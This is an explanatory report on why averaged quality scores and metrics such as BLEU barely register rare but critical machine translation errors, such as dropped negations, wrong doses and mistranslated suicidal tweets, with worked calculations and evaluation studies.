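# Why aggregate quality scores can hide rare but severe errors in model outputs

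## Quality scores, severe errors and why translation is the test case

Developers of machine translation systems, and of language models in general, usually judge a system by an aggregate score, which is most often the mean of the quality scores for many outputs. This makes systems easy to compare but gives little information about the worst outputs, which can matter most because a single mistranslated sentence can cause an injury.

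Google Translate turned an Arabic tweet that said "I really want to commit suicide" into "I really don't want to commit suicide". The Arabic sentence has a negative particle in an unusual place before the verb, where it strengthens the statement, but the system treated it as an ordinary "not". Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024), in *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, gathered about 800 tweets on mental health whose English translations contain errors this serious, and scored them with common automatic metrics. BERTScore, which matches the words of a translation to those of a correct version by similarity of meaning, averaged 0.91 out of 1. Every translation in the set contains a dangerous error, so the average wasn't raised by good ones. Other metrics gave lower scores (BLEU, described below, gave 0.30), and BERTScore itself fell to 0.51 after rescaling, so some of the 0.91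 comes from the metric's scale. But anyone who saw only the 0.91 would have had no reason to check the translations.

### How a translation test works

In a translation test, each system translates source texts it has not seen. People or software then score the output in segments, which range from a sentence to a paragraph. The system's score is the mean of its segment scores, and this score determines its rank in papers and press releases.

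Scores are often averaged more than once. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) scored speech transcripts one utterance at a time, with about eight utterances to a document, and took the mean as the document's score. Averaging over documents then adds a second layer.

The best-known tests of this kind are the shared tasks of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, in which research groups and companies translate the same texts. For the latest round, WMT (2026) chose material such as news, social media posts and spoken dialogue, and planned to have people judge nearly every system. The organisers had previously used automatic scores to drop weak systems before any person looked at them, so an aggregate score could determine which systems human annotators saw.

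Many automatic metrics need a reference, a human translation to compare with the system's output. But in the call for its 2026 evaluation task, WMT (2026) warned that the available references would all be machine output that people had corrected or software had selected.

BLEU, the oldest metric still in wide use, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference and penalizes translations that are too short. COMET is a family of neural metrics that learn from human ratings to predict the rating a person would give. Some metrics use only the source and the translation, an approach called quality estimation. It is the only option when a system is already in use and no reference is available.

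Human scoring follows two main schemes. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), annotators mark each error with its type and severity, and the score is a weighted sum of the errors. In ESA (Error Span Annotation), annotators mark errors as minor or major, then rate the whole segment from 0 to 100.

These scores are useful mainly for comparison with other scores from the same test, and they are not percentages of correctness. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) points out that one COMET model for quality estimation puts most translations between 60 and 80 per cent. It also shows a typical item from WMT26, a remark about a racehorse, with four Czech translations. Human ratings ran from 70 to 100, and the translation that people rated lowest got the highest score from the metric. Metric scores and human ratings can also order languages differently. Among the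 best-rated translations from WMT25, Kanojia and colleagues found a mean human rating of 98.9 for English into Simplified Chinese and 83.4 for English into Icelandic, while xCOMET, a metric from the COMET family, gave the Icelandic ones a higher score, at 0.52 against 0.46.

### What counts as a critical error

WMT's *Shared Task* (2021), the announcement of that year's quality estimation competition, called for systems that could detect critical errors. It defined these as translations that depart from the source in a misleading way and "may carry health, safety, legal, reputation, religious or financial implications". Professional translators labelled the data using five categories, which Specia's *Critical error categories and examples* illustrates with faulty translations translated back into English.

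| Category | Source | Translation, back in English |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | You're a band of brothers | You are a band of bastards |
| Health or safety | Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus | Shake hands, or you will catch the coronavirus |
| Named entities | LG releases new smartphone | Samsung releases new smartphone |
| Polarity or negation | Don't buy this product! | Do buy this product! |
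| Numbers and units | The meeting is at 8am | The meeting is at 8pm |

A translation can introduce a severe error by adding, deleting or mistranslating content. A system that drops the advice on hand-washing and leaves only "You will catch the coronavirus" has made a safety error. One that softens an insult has made a toxicity error, since the reader no longer knows how hostile the message was. Polarity errors include replacing "possibly" with "with certainty", as well as errors involving the word "not". Converting 0 Celsius to 32 Fahrenheit is acceptable, as is faithfully translating an insult or bad travel advice. Awkward style, the wrong level of formality, bad grammar and small slips such as "Stop editing my site!" for "Stop editing my page!" do not count as severe errors as long as the reader still gets the meaning.

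These categories sort errors by the kind of meaning that changed, not by how much harm they cause. Confusing LG with Samsung will rarely hurt anyone, but confusing 8am with 8pm may make somebody miss a meeting or, on a medicine label, cause serious harm. The list is only a proxy for harm, but an annotator can apply it without guessing who will read the text and what they will do next. Specia's guidelines describe safety errors as a risk to the reader, which leaves out cases like the suicidal tweet, where the writer is the person in danger. Saadany and colleagues define the term more widely, to cover output that "dangerously deviates from the intended message", including errors that recur across a collection of texts and cause monitoring software to miss people who need help.

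This report grades errors as minor, major or critical. A minor error leaves the meaning intact, like the stray article in "The man was seeing the his wife". A major error misleads the reader or blocks understanding. For example, Zouhar and colleagues give a sentence about two nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record, which leading systems translated into Czech with the feminine word for nurse. The translation is plainly wrong but won't harm anyone. A critical error changes the meaning in a way that could harm someone, such as by giving the wrong dose or dropping a negation. Some schemes have no critical grade. ESA's most severe grade is major, so the nurse mistranslation and a reversed medical instruction can get the same grade.

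A critical error rate is the share of outputs with at least one critical error, so interpreting it also requires knowing whether an output is a sentence or a whole document. The WMT 2021 task labelled each sentence as positive if it contained at least one critical error. If leaflets of thirty sentences were labelled as whole documents instead, the rate would be higher for the same system and text, because a critical error in any one sentence would make the whole leaflet positive.

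### Rare, severe and hard to notice

Errors vary separately in how often they happen, how much damage they can do, and how likely anyone is to spot them, but people tend to confuse these properties with one another.

A translation that changes 1.5 milligrams to 15 in an otherwise perfect sentence contains a severe error that is very hard to notice. Gibberish is often harmless, because the reader can see that something has gone wrong and ask. Older systems produced a good deal of it, but neural systems learn to write grammatical text, so their mistakes are usually grammatical too. In one tweet from Saadany and colleagues' data, the Gulf Arabic verb for "want" was translated as "father", which turned "I want to die now" into "My father is now dead". Because the translation is a normal English sentence, an English reader has no cue that the writer is in danger.

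Whether an error is noticeable also depends on who is checking. A bilingual annotator with the source text can catch errors that someone reading only the translation could not. Software can miss errors that a reader of the target language would notice immediately. When Kanojia and colleagues used quality-estimation metrics to choose the best of many candidate translations, about 145 of the 3,277 chosen documents were in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian.

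Some critical errors are rare but regular, though people easily mistake rarity for randomness. Google Translate reversed the meaning of every tweet in the collection that used the negative particle for emphasis. It also consistently translated an expression meaning "I want to die and be released" as "I want to die and kill you", which makes a person in despair look like a threat to others. Such an error is rare in a test set only because the phrase that triggers it is rare there. For someone who writes in that dialect about that subject, it may happen most of the time. A critical error rate therefore depends on the mix of texts as well as the system, and a rate measured on news articles may be of little use to a crisis line.

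### Why translation, and how good it is now

All this also applies to summaries, speech transcripts and chat model answers, but this report focuses on translation because the evidence is better. The source text determines what the translation has to mean, so two annotators who disagree about whether a negation is missing can usually settle it. This is harder with a summary, which is supposed to leave things out. Researchers have also been collecting human judgements of translations every year, on shared texts and at scale. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, evaluated 60 systems and had professional annotators rate translations in about fifteen language pairs. Translation has also had public competitions devoted to critical errors.

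The systems in these tests are now very good. The WMT25 organisers deliberately chose difficult source texts and subtitled their paper "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Even so, when Kanojia and colleagues took the translation that people had rated highest for each of 1,409 paragraphs, the mean rating was 94.2 out of 100. Any single system would average less, because these translations were the best of a large pool. *North Small Translate* (2026), by developers at the AI company Cohere, describes WMT24++, an earlier test from English into 55 languages and dialects, as mostly "solved" by the top systems, and the WMT26 texts as significantly harder.

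In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), Kim, Park and Kim used an AI judge to rank the WMT26 entries, and translations that people wrote from scratch landed in the middle of the table. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 came consistently near the top, and machine output that a person had corrected took first or second place in every language pair where it was entered. The machine translations may really be better, or the judge may just give higher scores to text that stays close to the structure of the source. Kim, Park and Kim say that only human judgements could decide between the two explanations.

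There is some reason to doubt the language models that judge translations. For their benchmark, Zouhar and colleagues collected 3,456 inputs on which at least eight of ten translation systems had failed, and wrote a few rules for each about what a correct translation must get right. They then used language models both to check translations against the rules and to give an overall quality score without seeing the rules. The figures below come from one of these models, Gemma 4, on a text-only subset of 911 items.

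| Translation | Passes all rules (%) | Overall quality score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.1 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4 | 87.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 29 models tested but failed more than half the items. Even so, its translations and those of GPT-5.6 Sol received higher overall quality scores than the human translations.

The human pass rate is inflated because the same person wrote each set of rules and the translation that had to satisfy them. But when other annotators scored a sample without seeing the rules, they also rated the human translations above Gemini's, 81.4 to 77.0, and the gap grew to more than twenty points after they read the rules. Most of these failures are surely not critical errors in the sense used here, and the benchmark is not designed to represent ordinary use. It does show that a strong system can get the central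 point of a text wrong and still receive a high general score.

The problem becomes harder to see as systems improve, because serious errors become rarer and more of the difference between two good systems comes from matters of taste. Most of the errors that annotators marked in the racehorse item from WMT26 were subjective preferences. If a system's mean rises from 93 to 94, it could have stopped reversing negations or found a more elegant word for "gallop", and a reader can't tell which from the mean alone. The public still regards machine translation as unreliable, and Zouhar and colleagues suggest this is because one critical failure can be enough to destroy a user's trust.

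Papers now routinely remark that the usual metrics miss such failures. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) makes this point about BLEU and COMET in its introduction, then moves on to detection. It is less obvious at which step the error is lost. A wrong dose can change a ranking only if the test set includes a sentence with a dose, a metric or an annotator notices the error and marks it down heavily, and the penalty is still large enough to matter after averaging. Whoever chose the metric must also have had some reason to prefer one that reacts to doses.

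## How averaging shrinks a rare severe error

Suppose that a test set does contain a sentence with a dose, and that the annotator notices the wrong number and gives the translation the lowest score on the scale. Averaging can still remove nearly all trace of the error. If a system would average s points without its severe errors, a fraction p of its outputs contain one, and each costs d points, then its mean score is

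(1 − p) × s + p × (s − d) = s − p × d

The severe errors therefore lower the mean by p × d. Since d can't exceed the range of the scale, a rare error has a small effect on the mean however much damage it does. On a scale from 0 to 100, a translation that would have scored 86 without the error can lose at most 86 points, whether the system got the brand of a phone wrong or multiplied a dose by ten.

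### Five failures in a thousand

Suppose two systems translate the same 1,000 sentences. System A scores 85 on all of them. System B scores 86 on 995 and 0 on the other five, where it reverses medical instructions. B's mean is 85.57, so B ranks above A. The five failures lower B's mean by 0.43 points, less than half of what B gains by scoring one point higher on the rest. B could fail on eleven sentences and still rank above A, even with each failure scored 0, the harshest penalty available. If annotators took off only 30 points for a reversed instruction, B could fail on 33.

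A high mean also rules out very little. On a 100-point scale, a set of outputs would have a mean of 94 if 94 per cent of them had perfect scores and the other 6 per cent had zeros. Real ratings surely don't look like this, but the mean alone can't rule it out. The mean would have to be at least 99.99 to guarantee no more than one zero in 10,000 outputs.

A service that produces a million translations a day at B's failure rate reverses 5,000 instructions a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a much rarer failure, with a probability of one in a million per query. At a million queries a day, this failure still produces one harmful output a day on average, and people now send language models billions of queries a day. On a 100-point scale, a failure this rare lowers the mean by at most a ten-thousandth of a point.

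### The loss compared with ordinary noise

Human ratings vary so much that a test of the usual size would not reliably detect a loss of 0.43 points. The standard error of a mean measures how far the mean is likely to be off by chance, and it equals the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of their number. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) examined about 4,000 comparisons between pairs of systems at Microsoft, each with roughly 600 human ratings per system on a scale from 0 to 100. They found standard deviations of 26 to 29 points in three sets of published ratings. With 600 ratings, that gives a standard error of 1.1 to 1.2 points for one system's mean and 1.5 to 1.7 for the difference between two. Each system would need at least 30,000 ratings for a loss of 0.43 points to equal two standard errors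 of the difference.

The differences between real systems are often small too. For English into French, Wei and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's tests could reliably detect differences of 3.8 points or more, but the median difference between two systems was 1.2 points.

Comparing two systems sentence by sentence, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reduces the noise because both tend to do well on the same easy items. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.1 or 1.2 points, which is still more than twice the loss. But items from the same document are often similar, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 after accounting for this similarity, compared with 0.44 from the simple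 formula.

In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated 307 segments from each of nine English–Korean systems and from a human translation, with two raters per segment. When the raters saw whole documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human translation by 0.19 points, and GPT-4.1 beat a system called Wenyiil by 0.05. A severe error that dropped a single segment from 92 to 0 would lower a system's mean by 0.3 points, enough to reverse either result. Chance could also reverse results this close, and Kim and colleagues treat both pairs as statistical ties.

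Collecting more ratings would make the means more precise, but system B's true mean is higher than system A's, so a larger test would only make people more confident in choosing B.

The gap between two mean scores combines the difference in ordinary quality with the difference in p × d, and the latter shrinks towards zero as severe errors become rarer. *North Small Translate* reports that on the nearly solved WMT24 test set, gaps in xCOMET scores depend more on which wording xCOMET scores higher than on actual errors.

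### Documents, languages and domains

A patient usually reads a whole leaflet, so the share of leaflets with a critical error may matter more than the share of sentences. If each sentence fails with probability p, and failures are independent of one another, all n sentences in a leaflet are free of failures with probability (1 − p)^n. The leaflet then contains at least one failure with probability

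1 − (1 − p)^n

If errors occur independently, B's rate of 0.5 per cent per sentence gives a 3.9 per cent chance of at least one severe error in a document of eight sentences, 14 per cent in one of thirty and 39 per cent in one of a hundred.

Failures are rarely independent. A system that mistranslates the name of a drug once will probably do it again further down the page. This clustering lowers the share of documents affected. If 0.5 per cent of sentences fail, the share of thirty-sentence leaflets affected can range from 0.5 per cent, if every sentence of a bad leaflet fails, to 15 per cent, if no leaflet contains two failures. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), a hospital study, found errors that could affect care in 10 of 148 Spanish sections for both AI and professional translators, but these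 were spread over 8 of 34 documents for the AI and 4 for the professionals.

A document score can still hide a severe error if it is the mean of segment scores, as it is under ESA. If 29 sentences in a leaflet score 86 and one reversed instruction scores 0, the leaflet gets 83.1, which a slightly weaker leaflet with no severe error could also get.

An average over segments can also miss errors that no single segment contains, such as a drug that has one name in the first paragraph and another in the second. Kim and colleagues tested whether ESA scores reflect inconsistency by assembling documents from segments translated by different systems. When asked which of two versions looked like the work of a single translator, readers chose the consistent one 87.3 per cent of the time. But annotators using ESA gave the mixed documents a mean score of 86.9 and the consistent ones 86.1. This suggests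 that people can see a problem across segments without it affecting the average. The experiment covers only one language pair and a general kind of inconsistency, so it doesn't prove that annotators would overlook a change in a drug's name.

Averaging over languages, domains or groups of users works the same way as averaging over sentences. If a group makes up a share w of the test set and scores g points below the rest, it lowers the overall mean by w × g points. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) describes a system that is right on every item from one group and wrong on every item from another. If the second group makes up 5 per cent of the items, the system's overall accuracy is 95 per cent.

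NIST, the US standards agency, tested commercial face-recognition systems for decades before comparing their error rates by race, sex, age and country of birth in a 2019 evaluation. Medical researchers use the term hidden stratification when an overall score hides poor results in a subgroup. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an imaging model with high overall accuracy that consistently misses a rare but aggressive type of cancer. In the hospital study, Martos and colleagues found a similar gap between languages. On a five-point scale where 5 means that errors had no effect on care, the AI translations averaged 3.53 across four languages, but 4.66 for Spanish and 2.43 for Somali.

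Reporting each group separately is a good remedy, but it only works for groups that somebody has thought to define. Separate scores for Arabic, or even for Arabic tweets about mental health, would still have mixed tweets whose meaning Google Translate reversed with others it translated correctly.

### Whether the average is at fault

Averages are still useful for some purposes. For example, to work out how much harm a translation system will do in a year, a hospital has to multiply the harm from each kind of output by how often that output occurs, and add up the results. This is expected harm, and it is usually the right quantity to minimise for someone who makes many similar decisions whose consequences add up.

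Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022) go further in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* and argue that an average of this kind is the only acceptable way to compare classifiers, programs that sort items into classes. They start from the principle in decision theory that a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. In their example, a factory uses a classifier to sort electronic components by how long they will last. Short-lived components are more powerful and go into expensive devices, but they cause extreme damage in devices that need long-lived ones.

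| Component | Label from classifier | Net gain ($) | Share with classifier A (%) | Share with classifier B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | Long-lived | 15 | 27 | 43 |
| Short-lived | Long-lived | −335 | 15 | 18 |
| Long-lived | Short-lived | −35 | 23 | 7 |
| Short-lived | Short-lived | 165 | 35 | 32 |

Classifier B is right 75 per cent of the time and classifier A 62 per cent. B also does better on most of the other standard metrics. But if the factory weights each outcome's gain or loss by how often it occurs, it finds that A earns an average of $3.50 per component and B loses $3.50, because B makes the one very expensive mistake slightly more often. Accuracy and net gain are both averages over the same components, and they rank the classifiers differently only because they assign different values to the outcomes.

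A mean quality score weighs failures against improvements, but when the scores are bounded and don't track harm, it can give a severe failure too little weight. Suppose translation system B scores one point higher than system A on 995 sentences but scores 0 instead of 85 on five others. Each failure loses 85 points, so it cancels only 85 of the one-point improvements. For A to have the higher mean, each failure would have to cancel more than 199. Many people would accept 199 slightly clumsier sentences to avoid one reversed medical instruction, but a scale from 0 to 100 can't express that preference because B's score can't fall below 0.

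Error rates have the same weakness because they count every error equally. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that ranking classifiers by accuracy amounts to minimising regret, the average harm from wrong decisions, assuming false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. In criminal sentencing, that assumption would mean wrongful imprisonment is no worse than wrongful release.

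Two language models can have the same error rate but make errors of very different severity. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models and graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6 per cent. In the upper part of the scale, errors became about 4.5 times rarer with each additional point of severity for DeepSeek but about 13 times rarer for Ministral, so DeepSeek's errors were more often extreme.

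The exact figures deserve caution, because the ranking of models by this measure hardly resembled the original when Wang merged the nine severity levels into five. An attempt to predict severe errors on hard questions from errors on easy ones also failed, coming within a factor of 1.5 of the true count for only four of the 21 models. This suggests that evaluators can't work out how often a model fails badly by studying its ordinary mistakes.

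An evaluator who weights errors by harm has to decide how bad each one is, and people will disagree. Dyrland and colleagues found that rough values are often good enough. Even when the values were off by as much as 20 per cent of the highest utility, their method ranked more pairs of classifiers correctly than the popular metrics did. But estimates of the harm from a mistranslated dose could easily be off by much more than that, since the harm depends on the drug, the patient and whether a pharmacist notices.

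Some people would also object to expected harm on ethical grounds, because it allows small benefits to many readers to outweigh a serious injury to one, however heavily the injury is weighted. They may prefer a fixed limit on the critical error rate, or a measure such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is calculated from only the worst outputs.

### Why harm is harder to estimate

Suppose that the evaluator counts each reversed instruction as a loss of 10,000 points. System B's five failures now add up to an average loss of 50 points per sentence, and no improvement in style can make up for that. But the estimate of 50 depends entirely on five events, and another 1,000 sentences might easily contain three failures or eight, which would change it to 30 or 80. If N is the number of outputs tested, the expected number of failures is Np, and for rare failures the relative standard error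 of the estimate is about

1 / √(Np)

With five expected failures, this is 45 per cent. Reducing it to 10 per cent takes about 100 failures, which at B's rate means checking 20,000 sentences.

This calculation assumes that all failures are equally harmful. When they aren't, the uncertainty is larger, because a single very bad case can make up most of the total harm. If the harm per failure has a standard deviation twice its mean, five expected failures give a relative error of 100 per cent. If the test finds no failures, the estimated harm is zero however few outputs the evaluator checked, so the result needs an upper confidence bound.

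The mean of a bounded score is easy to estimate. Scores between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above 50, so the standard error of a mean of 600 independent ratings is at most about two points. But the same bound stops the score from reflecting severe harm.

When severe errors are weighted heavily enough, average harm is roughly the severe error rate multiplied by that weight. An evaluator can report this rate next to the mean quality score and let each user choose the weight. A hospital and a travel website could choose different weights and so reasonably pick different systems based on the same two numbers.

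### When a plain mean is enough

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* argues that accuracy is meaningful only when different errors do similar harm, the mix of cases is stable, and people agree on the trade-offs. Much the same is true of a mean quality score. It works well for comparing two versions of a system that translates film subtitles, where the worst likely outcome is a confused viewer. It can also work when a professional translator checks every sentence against the source and catches the serious errors. The main harm from an error is then the time it takes to correct, which the evaluator can measure and average directly.

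A plain mean ranks the better system higher when the difference in ordinary quality is larger than the difference in severe error rates multiplied by the actual harm of such an error. If systems A and B were translating hotel reviews, a reversed sentence might well matter less than 199 small improvements in style, in which case B would be the right choice.

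## Why BLEU barely moves when a sentence reverses its meaning

The examples so far used an assumed loss of 30 to 86 points for a reversed instruction, which lowers the mean of 1,000 sentences by 0.03 to 0.09 points. BLEU typically falls by even less, about 0.01 points over 1,000 sentences, when a system drops a single "not". A harmless synonym can lower the score slightly more.

### The formula

The word sequences that BLEU counts are n-grams, where n is the number of words, and a test can supply more than one reference to match them against. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, defined the score as

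BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four-word sequences. People often multiply the result by 100.

To get each share, the software counts the matches in every sentence, adds them up over the whole test set, and divides by the number of n-grams of that length in the output. A word can match only as many times as it appears in the reference, a limit called clipping. If the output is "the the the the the the the" and the reference is "The cat is on the mat", only two of the seven words count as matches, whereas without clipping all seven would count and p₁ would be perfect.

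The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four shares. Papineni and colleagues chose it because the shares shrink roughly exponentially as n grows, so single words would dominate an ordinary average. In a geometric mean, halving p₄ lowers the score as much as halving p₁.

BP, the brevity penalty, is needed because the four shares measure only how much of the output matches the references, so a system could raise them by leaving out everything difficult. For example, the output "of the" can have a perfect p₁ and p₂ even when the references are full sentences. If the outputs for the whole test set have c words in total and the references have r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Because these are totals, extra words in one sentence can offset the length lost when another is missing a "not".

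### Deleting one "not"

Suppose a system translates 1,000 segments into 25 words each, and its output is slightly longer overall than the reference. If the shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference are 0.65, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.20, its BLEU score is about 35.5. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* describes scores from 30 to 40 as "understandable to good translations".

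If a "not" in the middle of a sentence and the words around it all match the reference, deleting it removes one matching 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams. The total number of n-grams of each length in the output also falls by one.

| n | N-grams before | Matches before | N-grams after | Matches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 16,250 | 24,999 | 16,249 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 10,080 | 23,999 | 10,078 |
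| 3 | 23,000 | 6,670 | 22,999 | 6,667 |
| 4 | 22,000 | 4,400 | 21,999 | 4,396 |

BLEU falls by 0.013, from 35.473 to 35.460, and still rounds to 35.5. If the output had been exactly as long as the reference, the brevity penalty would have added about 0.001 to the loss.

Many reversals lower BLEU by less than this. In a sentence that starts with "Do not", the negation is the second word, so it belongs to only two 3-grams and two 4-grams, and deleting it lowers BLEU by 0.007 points. If "not" matched the reference but none of the longer sequences around it did, deleting it would raise BLEU by about 0.001, because the output would contain fewer unmatched sequences.

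Ten reversals of the kind that lowers BLEU more, affecting one per cent of the segments, reduce the score by 0.13. An error rate of one per cent is realistic for small models. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, which preserved whether a sentence was affirmative or negative in at least 97 per cent of translations from English and 93 per cent of those into English. *It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) found negation in 9.6 to 20 per cent of the source sentences in WMT's 2018 and 2019 tests. Together, these figures suggest that such models get the negation wrong in at most about 14 of every 1,000 sentences.

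### What a harmless change costs

Replacing a matched word with a synonym breaks the same ten n-grams as deleting "not", but the output stays the same length, so the loss is slightly larger, 0.014 points. A system that reverses the meaning of ten sentences can therefore recover the whole loss by using the reference's word instead of a synonym in nine others. Rewording three consecutive words breaks eighteen n-grams and lowers the score by 0.024. Changing a dose from 1.5 milligrams to 15 lowers it by 0.014, the same as a synonym, because BLEU depends only on whether the words match.

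Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, tested the same comparison on 100 restaurant reviews. They changed one word in each review, either harmlessly or in a way that reversed the opinion. For example, they changed "the staff was so horrible to us" to "horrible to him" for the harmless error and "nice to us" for the critical one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the mean scores for harmless and critical errors differed by at most three points on each of the three metrics. A review calling a pizza "the worst" instead of "the best" got a BLEU score of 73, while one that changed "thin crusted pizza" to "thin layer pizza" got 76. This small gap may come from the position of the changed words, since a word near the end of a sentence belongs to fewer n-grams.

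BLEU gives every word the same weight, regardless of meaning. Google Cloud points out that dropping the word "a" gets the same penalty as replacing NASA with ESA. Weighting words by type can make a metric even less sensitive to negation. Some versions of METEOR, a later metric that also accepts synonyms, give less weight to function words, including "not". Twitter's translation tool turned an Arabic tweet ending "may God not forgive you" into "may God forgive you", and Saadany and Orăsan found that the translation still scored 0.91 out of 1 on METEOR, compared with 0.99 for a correct one.

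### Pooling counts or averaging sentences

The loss is small for two reasons. First, BLEU gives every word equal weight, so a 25-word translation that matches its reference except for a missing "not" would score 89 out of 100 on its own, the same as one with a single harmless synonym. Second, BLEU pools n-gram counts across the test set, where the ten lost matches are a tiny fraction of the 94,000 n-grams.

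The alternative to pooling is to calculate BLEU for each sentence and take the mean. The two methods weight sentences differently. If sentence i has wᵢ n-grams of a given length, of which mᵢ match, and the whole output has W, the pooled share is

Σ mᵢ / W = Σ (wᵢ / W) × (mᵢ / wᵢ)

Pooling therefore weights each sentence by its length, so a forty-word sentence has about four times the influence of a ten-word warning, whereas a plain mean counts them equally. The two methods can give considerably different scores. For one speech translation system, *The TCG CREST -- RKMVERI Submission* (2025) reports a pooled BLEU of 20.9 but a mean of 16.6 over audio files.

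*Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2025) compares the two methods using data from WMT's 2023 metrics task. It also tests chrF, which resembles BLEU but counts sequences of characters. The table shows how closely each system-level score correlated with MQM scores from human annotators, averaged over three language pairs.

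| Metric | Pooled counts | Mean of sentence scores |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.425 | 0.776 |
| chrF | 0.392 | 0.806 |

Sentence averaging closed much of the gap between the n-gram metrics and COMET, a learned metric that reached 0.923. Cavalin and colleagues recommend that researchers stop pooling.

The true improvement is probably smaller. Cavalin and colleagues also averaged pooled BLEU over 1,000 random resamples of each test set. These averages should be close to ordinary pooled BLEU, since they also weight sentences by length. When Papineni and colleagues split 500 sentences into 20 blocks, the mean of the block scores was within 0.003 of the pooled score for every system, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the resampled scores had a correlation of 0.762 with the MQM scores, almost as high as for sentence averaging. This suggests that length weighting explains little of the gap, and that there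 may be a problem with how the ordinary pooled scores were calculated.

WMT's 2024 metrics task results also suggest that pooling has a small effect. In *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) gave pooled BLEU an overall score of 0.589 for agreement with human ratings, compared with 0.725 for the best metric. spBLEU, a variant that splits words into smaller pieces and averages over segments, got 0.593. The overall score also covers ratings of individual segments, where there is nothing to pool, so this isn't a clean test of pooling.

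Whatever averaging does for agreement with human ratings, it doesn't make BLEU sensitive to meaning. Take a six-word warning:

| Text | Sentence BLEU (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Do not take this with alcohol (reference) | 100 |
| Do take this with alcohol | 58 |
| Do not consume this with alcohol | 0 |

The harmless version scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, which makes p₄ zero. Common software replaces that zero with a small number, but this raises the score only to 38. Averaging does increase the penalty for a reversal in a short warning. In a test of 1,000 sentences, the reversal would lower the mean by 0.042 points, but the harmless synonym would lower it by 0.062 even with the software's adjustment.

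### Why word overlap seemed good enough

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for developers who changed their systems daily and couldn't wait weeks or months for people to judge each version. They didn't expect it to be right about individual sentences, but they expected its errors to cancel out over a large test set, which they summed up as "quantity leads to quality". For example, BLEU unfairly penalizes a system that writes "East Asian economy" when all the references have "economy of East Asia", but it also unfairly penalizes other systems on other sentences.

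"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" compared translations from Chinese by three commercial systems and two people, which judges rated from 1 to 5. BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of English speakers and 0.96 with those of Chinese speakers living in the United States. This was good evidence for its time, but the translations differed so much in quality that a few lost negations would hardly have affected their ranking. The best machine had a BLEU score of 9.3 and the better human translator 25.7. The English speakers also judged only readability and fluency, so a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning could still have received full marks.

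Averaging over many sentences cancels out scoring errors when they go in both directions. BLEU consistently penalises reversed sentences too little, so adding more sentences doesn't correct the error. A system that reverses meanings more often has its score inflated more.

Researchers have long known about this weakness. In Slator's *How BLEU Measures Translation and Why It Matters*, Rico Sennrich, an early developer of neural translation, said that BLEU was essential for quick feedback but might barely penalise a small change that completely altered the meaning. Hossain and colleagues give an example of a reversed meaning from the best Turkish–English system at WMT 2018. The reference translation was "Don't run for public office", as advice to people who can't take heat from voters, but the system produced "you're a candidate for state duty".

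Hossain and colleagues also checked how closely BLEU and humans agreed in ranking the 2018 systems, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For Chinese into English, τ was 0.80 on sentences without negation and 0.47 on sentences with it. For Russian into English, it fell from 0.79 to 0.64. Some of the drop may be noise, since fewer sentences contain negation, and for English into Turkish the agreement was better with negation. They still concluded that BLEU was the least suitable of the three metrics they tested for sentences with negation.

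### Where BLEU is still used

Cavalin and colleagues examined 345 translation papers from two major conferences between 2020 and 2023 and found that 341 reported BLEU. Only ten stated whether they had pooled counts across sentences or averaged sentence scores. One reason to keep BLEU is to allow comparison with older work. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) notes that nearly all translation papers used it as their main metric until recently. Another reason is that learned metrics cover only about a hundred of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, while BLEU needs only a reference translation.

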